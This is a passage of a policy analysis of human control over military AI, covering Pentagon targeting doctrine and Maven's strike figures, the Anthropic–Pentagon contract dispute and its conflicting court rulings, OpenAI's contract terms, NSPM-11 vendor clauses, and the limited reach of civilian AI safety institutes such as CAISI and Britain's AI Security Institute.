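In practice, individual attacks are approved mainly under targeting doctrine and rules of engagement. Doctrine describes how staffs find, check and rank targets and match them with weapons. Rules of engagement set out who may order an attack and in what circumstances. A change to either could remove a person from the decision to strike without any amendment to Directive 3000.09.

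Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine, which is not public. According to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by Russian state media, people initiate actions under the current rules, but the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The reported rationale is that the pace of war and adversaries' progress may make full autonomy necessary. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff attributed the revision to years of study and lessons from operations. A Russian outlet's translation is weak evidence of the doctrine's exact wording, which matters a great deal here.

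If the summary is accurate, the doctrine foresees a change that it does not yet allow. The change would also be less of a break with written policy than it may sound, because the directive already allows weapons that start an attack under an operator's supervision, and most of those need senior approval only for uses other than defence against incoming fire. The larger change would be in planned bombing, where a strike now requires a person to act. Under the new arrangement, the strike would go ahead unless a person stopped it, so a tired or distracted officer who did nothing would in effect have approved it.

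Schogol, a reporter for the military news site Task & Purpose, quotes the retired general Ross Coffman contrasting American practice with that of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Coffman thinks those countries want weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. His comparison supports the argument that American forces may need to match an enemy's speed, but it rests on his own assessment rather than on documented policy in all four countries.

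The question of human control over the use of force will fall to Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a four-star headquarters with "service-like authorities" to speed up the use of drones and robots in all the forces. Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026 and wants to establish it by 1 October 2027, which requires legislation. A team called Project Agincourt is doing the preparatory work. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander. According to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

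According to the memo, the command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned weapons at scale and win "the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy's losses should cost more than U.S. losses. Neither the announcement nor the memo, as Vincent reported them, mentions Directive 3000.09 or human judgment. The existing rules would still apply, since every combatant commander must use autonomous weapons as senior officials approved them. But the heads of the military departments and of Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment, are responsible for designing weapons for human judgment and certifying operators' training. If the new command also develops weapons, the department will have to give its commander the same duties, most naturally in the revised directive.

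### 13,000 targets in 38 days

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, shows why approval alone is a poor measure of control. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes it as a digital mission control platform with a map display, used at every American combatant command. In a March memo, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made it a permanent programme with stable funding.

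Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with a large part in the 2026 strikes on Iran. GovCIO Media's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation* paraphrases him as saying that it helped to "identify and coordinate attacks on 13,000 targets over 38 days", an average of 342 targets a day, or one every 4.2 minutes.

The figure does not show that officers spent about four minutes on each target, because many people can review targets at once. The number of reviewers at work at any moment equals the rate at which targets arrive multiplied by the time each review takes. The table applies this formula to the average day and to the first 24 hours, when forces reportedly carried out about 1,000 attacks. It assumes one reviewer per target, eight hours of review per person per day, and one target for each attack.

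| Review time per target | Reviewers needed on an average day (342 targets) | Reviewers needed on the first day (1,000 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 8 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 43 | 125 |
| 4 hours | 171 | 500 |

The average number of targets per day does not show whether people review each one carefully. A campaign of this size has thousands of staff, so they could spend even four hours on each target on an average day. The average is equally consistent with twenty seconds per target, which is how long press reports said Israeli officers spent checking some targets in Gaza.

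At that average, a commander who personally approved every target and worked twelve hours a day would have about two minutes for each. Commanders normally delegate this authority, so the actual time per target depended on how many officers held it and how the targets were divided among them. Stanley did not report either.

Other features of the count make it harder still to interpret:

- Staff may have chosen many of the targets months before the war, especially those for the opening day. A fast rate of attack can follow slow preparation.
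- "Identify and coordinate" covers several jobs. The software may have proposed some targets and only helped to schedule the attacks on others.
- Nobody has said how many proposals officers rejected, so the 13,000 could be what remained of a list of 13,100 or of 50,000.

Better evidence would be the median time per target, the rejection rate, and the share of mistakes officers catch when trainers deliberately add some to the list. The department could publish these figures after a campaign without revealing future targets.

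To check a proposed target properly, a reviewer needs time, a second source of information, such as a recent photograph, and the authority to wait for it. In February 2026 an American strike hit an Iranian school that, according to NOTUS, the military had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. ABC17 News reported that Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 or more children. Whether AI contributed is unknown. But an officer who checks a target against the same outdated database will confirm the error, however long the check takes.

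Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions". The Maven figures are compatible with that statement, because an officer who accepts a proposal has made a decision. They are also compatible with Directive 3000.09, because Maven is not a weapon, and a weapon remains semi-autonomous when software shows its operator possible targets. The broader ethical principles of 2020 do apply and require "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but they set no minimum time for review. Article 14 would add a duty to guard against automation bias if it covered armies, but it sets no minimum time either.

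### What the same governments promised abroad

In February 2023 the US government launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It issued the final version that November, and more than fifty states, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia, have endorsed it. The declaration is not binding and does not require human control. It asks states to ensure that military personnel exercise "appropriate care", that senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and that systems can be shut down if they behave in unintended ways.

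The declaration covers all military AI, and in that respect the American government promised more abroad than it had written into its own weapons directive. Under the declaration, states should train users well enough to reduce automation bias, which would apply to an officer using Maven. This training provision is the closest the declaration comes to the civilian standard in Article 14.

American support for such texts has since weakened. At the third international summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries endorsed the declaration, according to Reuters. The declaration's principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Britain, France and Germany signed it, but the United States and China did not. The United States had endorsed the document from the previous summit, held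 in Seoul in 2024.

The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. According to the Lieber Institute article, more than 70 states at the March 2026 session supported a binding standard of meaningful human control or of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It argued that the law of armed conflict already requires human judgment, that fixed thresholds would constrain only the states that obey them, and that people remain accountable whatever the weapon does.

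The American objection to the word "control" is consistent with the directive, and in a sense more candid than the assurance that a human is always in the loop. A government certain that a human would approve every strike would lose little by accepting the word. The objection makes sense only if the United States wants to keep the option of weapons that attack without such approval.

British policy is closer to the draft UN wording. The ministry accepts "meaningful human control" as a description of its own aim, and "context-appropriate" appears in both texts. Yet Britain has long argued that existing law is sufficient and no new treaty is necessary. The ministry risks little by accepting a phrase in its own policy, where it alone decides what the phrase means, but under a treaty other states could dispute its interpretation.

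On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at the convention's review conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and the conference did not decide whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

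The decision matters most for the EU, whose lawmakers left military AI to public international law when they wrote the AI Act. International law contains nothing specific on how much control a person must keep over an autonomous weapon. France and Germany have argued at the UN for banning weapons that operate wholly outside human control and regulating the others. If the UN experts fail to agree by late 2028, European armies will still have only national policy on human control.

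## Limits on use and the Anthropic dispute

Companies that sell AI models to armed forces also set rules on human control in their customer terms. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department excluded the company from its contracts as a security risk, and two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether it could do so.

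### Law, policy and the vendor's terms

The law, the government's own policy and the vendor's usage policy can each limit how an army uses a model. Legislatures make the law, courts can enforce it, and it applies whichever model the army buys. The government sets policy for itself, as in Directive 3000.09, and the officials in charge can rewrite it. The vendor writes its usage policy, which is part of a contract and covers only that vendor's products. The usual remedy for a breach is to end the service.

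A usage policy is also separate from the refusals that a developer trains into a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, and could not see what officials asked the model. In practice, the policy depended on the department keeping its word.

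Suppose an intelligence analyst wants a model to combine phone-location records on a million Americans, bought from data brokers, and work out where each person goes every day. The law may well allow this, because American agencies have long argued that they need no warrant for data anyone can buy. Department policy might forbid it, but the department can change its policy. A vendor's ban on mass surveillance could be the only limit the department could not lift by itself.

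### "Any lawful use" and civilian contracts

Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum was meant to remove that last kind of limit. He asked for models "free from usage policy constraints" and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The law firm Holland & Knight warned vendors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that the clause could conflict with their usual safety guardrails and that they might need a separate military product.

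With a standard clause, officers who work with models from several companies do not have to remember which company forbids what, and a programme can replace one model with another without renegotiating what it may do. But "lawful" means little where legislators have not yet passed a law.

Civilian agencies have mostly bought AI on different terms. The budget office's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, covers matters such as data rights and dependence on one vendor. The office's later guidance on "unbiased" AI tells agencies to obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy as part of the product's documentation, so civilian buyers are expected to read a policy that military buyers are expected to have removed. This difference may be narrowing. In March 2026, days after the break with Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for civilian agencies, proposed a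 clause that would license AI systems for any lawful government purpose.

Civilian agencies have also run into limits that vendors set in the model rather than in the contract. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to give the agency suitable access. Government lawyers later cited the episode in court as evidence against the company, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the solution.

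### From contract to exclusion

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The company's policy for defence customers was already looser than its public one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, while both prohibitions were in force.

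The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the same two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the department's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged draft wording from December.

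Mistrust grew after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January and an Anthropic executive then asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic put on the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from a small news site. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use.

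On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but he demanded agreement to "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions, on the nearly opposite ground that the company was essential to national security.

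Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations" but that some uses were beyond what current AI could do safely and reliably. He said the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that depended on them six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic.

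The formal determination followed on 3 March. Anthropic received the notice the next day, and that morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days. The California court dates that order to 5 March, but Bot Mutiny, summarising the other court's opinion, dates it to 6 March.

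### One company, two laws

Hegseth had used two statutes, and each led to a different court. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), an essay on the law professors' blog Dorf on Law, explains that Anthropic had to sue twice because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review some designations, but it normally cannot be the first court to hear other claims. The company filed both cases on 9 March.

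| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| How | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
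| Warning to the company | Not required by the statute | Required, but the agency may delay it in an emergency |
| Reviewing court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction in March and in August ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the department had given up its main technical argument, and that Anthropic has no back door into models it has delivered, cannot change them or switch them off, and poses no more risk than any other maker of models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Government lawyers had argued that the department could not evaluate such models as it would hardware, calling them "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*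 (2026). The same is true of competitors' models.

The remaining issue, Lin wrote, was trust, and the department's reasons for distrusting Anthropic were largely about its public statements. In his four-page memorandum, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that the government had punished protected speech, denied the company a hearing before acting, and misapplied a statute aimed at hostile saboteurs. She also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, which the statute did not authorise, and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin stressed that the department could choose any AI vendor it liked.

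The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, reached the opposite conclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, started from the words "any person". He read "manipulate" to mean controlling something skilfully, whatever the motive, and "deny" to mean declining to grant. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those restrictions had stopped government users more than once. Because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", a company with noble intentions could still be a supply chain risk.

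Anthropic argued that it could not change models it had already delivered. The majority answered that the department needs new versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic would shape each new version in training. Katsas also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. He wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

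The argument about future versions is the strongest in the opinion, because no test of today's model can show what next year's will refuse. Its weakness is that every major developer would meet the definition, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The only protection left would be the secretary's duty to find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available, and here the court was satisfied with little evidence on that duty.

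Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented only on the meaning of the statute. Because the definition places "manipulate" among words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", she concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had announced its restrictions openly and put them in a contract. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief for Anthropic, argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to pressure contractors.

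### Can both rulings be right?

The two courts' rulings can be consistent because the statutes use different definitions. Under the narrower one, a company that openly limits its product may not be an "adversary" trying to "subvert" a system, but under the broader one it may still be a "person" able to restrict how the system works. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, and neither court binds the other.

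The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment and that the government had failed to prove it would have acted without that criticism. Katsas found no causal link. He reasoned that Amodei had argued for AI restrictions for years, and published a long essay on them in January, without losing any business, and that the department acted only when Amodei refused the contract term (reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

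Lin had the same timeline but emphasized that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, and that the threat of a designation came only after the argument had reached the newspapers. She was also reviewing more measures. Removing Claude from military systems looks like a purchasing decision, but a ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic is hard to explain as one. That difference could justify different conclusions if the department had separate reasons for each measure, but Hegseth made both formal decisions on the same day, and Michael's memorandum supplied most of the reasoning for both.

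In practice, civilian agencies may buy Claude, and defence contractors may use it in their other work. But MeriTalk noted in April, when the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the label, that contractors could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts. The civilian side of government therefore has the wider choice of product, which reverses the usual pattern. The exclusion may not have been complete even within the department. News reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin cited the reports as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage.

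Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the matter as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings for the executive since 2018. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that officials were expected to appeal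 against the August judgment too.

### The case for the government

The government's argument begins with accountability. Voters choose the president, and Congress and the courts can check the secretary, but nobody elects a software company's chief executive. Anthropic does not dispute this, and in his statement of 26 February Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

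Hegseth went further and argued that a usage policy stricter than the law gives a company "veto power" over operations. Whether it does depends on how the limit works. If the limit is fixed and both sides know it before signing, a commander can plan around it by using something else, as with a lorry's maximum load. A limit that the company can lift case by case is closer to a veto, and the department has some evidence of such a limit. Michael testified that in a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. The company may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for its answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

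Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when a mission depends on its product and the vendor reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer filed a brief for the government. Katsas likewise worried that models might shut down in the middle of an operation.

This is a good reason not to buy from Anthropic, but a weaker one for barring contractors from using Claude on work where neither reserved use could arise, such as writing code for a logistics system. To justify that bar, the government needs the further premise that the company might quietly make its model work against the customer. Government lawyers made that claim, but the department's only concrete examples were of open refusals and a question about an operation.

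### The case for the company

Anthropic's argument starts from a company's ordinary freedom to choose what it sells. Even Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The Defense Production Act is an exception, but Hegseth only threatened to use it. Anthropic also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor, which makes it hard to describe the refusal as holding the armed forces hostage.

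The company gave different reasons for its two limits. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The department could test that engineering judgment, and better models could make it obsolete. On surveillance, the company's argument was partly similar, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also reports that the company opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. A more accurate model would not remove that objection, so the charge that a company is making public policy is strongest against the surveillance limit.

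Critics of the company can also argue that, because very few firms build frontier models, a ban adopted by all of them would in effect set rules for the armed forces. That did not happen here, since Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

### Does the law already cover the reserved uses?

The Pentagon denied any interest in mass surveillance, "which is illegal", or in weapons without human involvement, according to a Fox News story carried by WFMD, a Maryland radio station. That is close to claiming that the law already prohibited both uses, which would make Anthropic's terms redundant and the dispute symbolic.

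No American statute or general rule of the law of armed conflict bans weapons that choose their own targets, and Defense Department Directive 3000.09 allows them after senior review. Anthropic's term would therefore have prohibited something the department's own rules permit.

The law on surveillance is less settled. The Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and statutes restrict wiretapping and the collection of Americans' communications. Much less law covers combining records that the government already holds or can buy. When a person had to read each record, the work kept such projects small. Amodei argued to the department that AI removes this practical barrier "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He is probably right, but that is as much a reason for Congress to act as it is for a contract clause.

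The department could reply that "mass surveillance" has no agreed legal definition, and that a vendor might apply the phrase to a lawful search for a terrorist cell. Defining the term in the contract would have reduced that risk. The two sides were still exchanging drafts on the day the exclusion took effect.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department hours after the break with Anthropic and later published part of the contract, but the full text is not public. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. In early March, after criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording barring the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially purchased personal data.

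The weapons term adds little, because it prohibits only what the department's own policy already prohibits. It might matter more if the department loosened that policy, since the published text refers to the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. OpenAI has said that this version would still apply to its models after a change, though that reading is untested.

The surveillance term is more substantial. It covers purchased data, where the law is weakest, although the word "intentionally" may exclude information collected by accident. On paper, OpenAI obtained something close to one of the two limits that Anthropic had lost its contracts over. One possible explanation is that the department objected less to the limit than to how Anthropic negotiated it, and Lin's account of the public quarrel supports this. Another is that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" first and presented its limits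 as descriptions of the law.

OpenAI also kept some technical control. It supplies the models through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and has staff with security clearances involved. In an internal message that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the filters block and whether the department can have them removed.

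### The vendor clauses in NSPM-11

Three months after the exclusion, the White House extended parts of this approach to all military and intelligence agencies. Under NSPM-11, their contracts must ensure that no company can "prevent use of" an AI system the agencies rely on, or disable or alter it, without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause covers what a vendor is able to do, so a promise not to interfere would not satisfy it.

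Copies of Claude Gov would apparently have met this standard once delivered, because Anthropic could not access or change them. A model run in the vendor's own cloud might not meet it, because the vendor can usually stop the service. OpenAI's filters could raise the same problem if they block a lawful request. It is also unclear whether a refusal learned in training counts as a capability to "prevent use". Katsas's reading of "deny" suggests that it might, in which case few commercial models would comply without changes.

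NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies may terminate for convenience, which normally means paying for work already done, or for default, which treats the contractor as at fault. Termination for default can make the company liable for the cost of a replacement and hurt its chances of winning later contracts.

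The White House did not specify how many incidents make a pattern or what kind of conduct counts. A vendor might worry about the clause if it reports a fault and withholds an update until the fault is fixed, or if its chief executive criticises a military policy while the company performs its contract in full. Ending a contract because of such criticism would raise the First Amendment question on which Lin and Katsas disagreed.

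## How far civilian safety institutes reach into military AI

Courts and contracts can settle who may use a model, but somebody still has to find out how it behaves. Civilian safety institutes already test products from the companies that supply the armed forces. Their reach, meaning what they can do about a military model, has four steps:

- Be informed: someone tells the institute which models the military uses and what has gone wrong with them.
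- Test: the institute's own staff can run the version the military uses.
- Set the method: military testers have to use tests or standards that the institute wrote.
- Stop use: the institute can block or end a deployment.

The steps are ordered by power, but a civilian body can reach a later step without taking the earlier ones. In 2014 the Pentagon chose to adopt a security framework and a catalogue of controls that NIST had written for civilian agencies, although NIST had no authority over the Pentagon's networks.

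### CAISI's mandate

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has no enforcement powers. It cannot fine a developer or delay a release, and it needs a company's agreement to test an unreleased model. It can test publicly available models without the developer's consent, as it did with China's DeepSeek. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and narrowed its mission to demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to comparing American models with foreign ones. He also told its staff to work with other agencies, including the Department of Defense, on evaluation methods.

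Lutnick made CAISI industry's main government contact for testing "commercial AI systems", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A chatbot an army buys off the shelf is plainly commercial, but the mandate does not specify whether a version the vendor has altered for a classified network also counts.

*Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes a September order that requires agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents about its powers use the older name.

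The US center for AI safety is also small, and its leadership is unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The Commerce Department hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

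Congress has considered giving the centre a statutory basis. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the centre's director set up a process for voluntary agreements to evaluate frontier systems, and a Senate bill has a section on the centre under the heading of voluntary standards. Neither appears to have become law. By contrast, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center has had a statutory basis since the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, according to the legal site Lawfare.

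### TRAINS and the May 2026 agreements

CAISI's regular link with the military is a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, published in November 2024, lists the first members. The Department of Defense took part through its Chief Digital and AI Office and the NSA, alongside the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, chaired the taskforce, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were participating.

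The taskforce's subjects include "conventional military capabilities". NIST described its purpose as maintaining American leadership and preventing adversaries from misusing American AI, so the relevant question is whether a public model could help a hostile army plan an attack, not whether the US Army's own software is reliable. Members share expertise and build tests together, but NIST mentioned no duty for the Pentagon to report on the systems it uses.

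NIST presented the TRAINS taskforce as carrying out NSM-25, a presidential memorandum that Trump revoked in June 2026. The taskforce can continue without the memorandum, but no public order now requires the department to take part.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The agreements cover tests before and after a model's public release, and staff from other agencies may take part. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. They remain voluntary and build on earlier deals that Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and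 xAI models* describes as voluntary.

White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down soon after it appeared, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). In June they also directed it to pause public reports on its reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on the Wall Street Journal. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter, published as Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), which pointed to the value of the centre's published work on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models. The centre was still not publishing in November.

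### Has CAISI tested a model in military service?

A safety institute tests a company's base model, the general version from which the company makes its products, for dangers to the public, such as whether it could help someone make a nerve agent or break into a power station. Testing the version the military deploys means checking whether it does its assigned job, with the military's data and tools, without getting the wrong people killed.

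CAISI tests AI models, but no public record shows that it has ever tested a military product. NIST's phrase "post-deployment assessment" refers to models already released to the public. Testing in a classified setting need not involve a military product either, because some questions about nuclear weapons are themselves secret. But CAISI has stopped publishing, and a test for the Pentagon would probably have been secret, so the lack of a public record doesn't rule one out.

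The written mandates are easier to check, and none of the recent ones gives CAISI the job.

| Document | Who does the work | CAISI's part |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Pentagon, intelligence director's office, NIST and CAISI refine the Pentagon's responsible AI frameworks and write an intelligence standard on AI assurance | Named as one of four |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, section 1533, December 2025 | A Pentagon team under the Chief Digital and AI Officer | Not named, but its results could count |
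| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Treasury, NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA | Not named; its parent NIST is consulted |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | NSA, for the defence secretary, and the intelligence director | Not named |

The Action Plan brought CAISI closest to setting a military method. *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, lists CAISI's joint task of revising the Pentagon's AI framework. But the plan is a statement of intent, and no revised framework naming CAISI appears to be public. Six months after the plan, Hegseth assigned the revision of the Pentagon's guidance to his own AI office.

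Section 1533 matters more because it is law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Pentagon's new assessment framework to include procedures for using other agencies' assessments to meet its requirements. CAISI's findings could therefore count towards a military approval. However, the Pentagon would decide which findings to accept, and every team member the law lists comes from inside the Pentagon. The provision could even reduce testing if officials accepted a clean report on a base model and skipped checking the version in use.

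The Pentagon must assess its "major" AI systems under this framework by January 2028. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year and meet other conditions, so the deadline would not apply to a targeting tool with 40 users. Congress also created a committee to write policy on evaluating advanced AI. Its members are senior Pentagon officials, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

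The White House left the Commerce Department off NSPM-11's list of fifteen addressees, which includes the Treasury and the government's personnel office. Nguyen and Horowitz read the memorandum as having the national security side build "its own assurance infrastructure", with its own evaluators, methods and test range. CAISI can influence this work only indirectly, if at all. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director must review the NSA's test methods before publication. Lutnick had invited both officials to co-manage CAISI that spring, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They could therefore ask CAISI's staff for comments, but they are not required to.

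CAISI cannot stop anyone from using an AI model, and its parent, the Commerce Department, can do so only through export controls. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled access. An export order like this would not apply to American forces using an American model.

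### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute, part of the science department, has about eight times CAISI's budget and closer ties to defence researchers. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, to assess risks from frontier AI. It said the institute would also cooperate with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Staff from the institute and the cyber centre have since written together about how outsiders should report ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

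These ties make it likely that the institute and the ministry inform each other, but they are research ties and give the institute no role in approvals. Under Joint Service Publication 936, people within defence assess and accept the risks of military AI, and no public document requires them to consult the institute. There is also no public record of the institute's staff testing a ministry system. Like CAISI, the institute has no statutory powers and needs developers' consent to test unreleased models.

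The British arrangement has a practical advantage. The defence laboratory's scientists have security clearances and work on military problems, so a joint test of a deployed system would mainly need a minister's decision. CAISI could assemble similar expertise through TRAINS, but on a much smaller budget.

### France's INESIA

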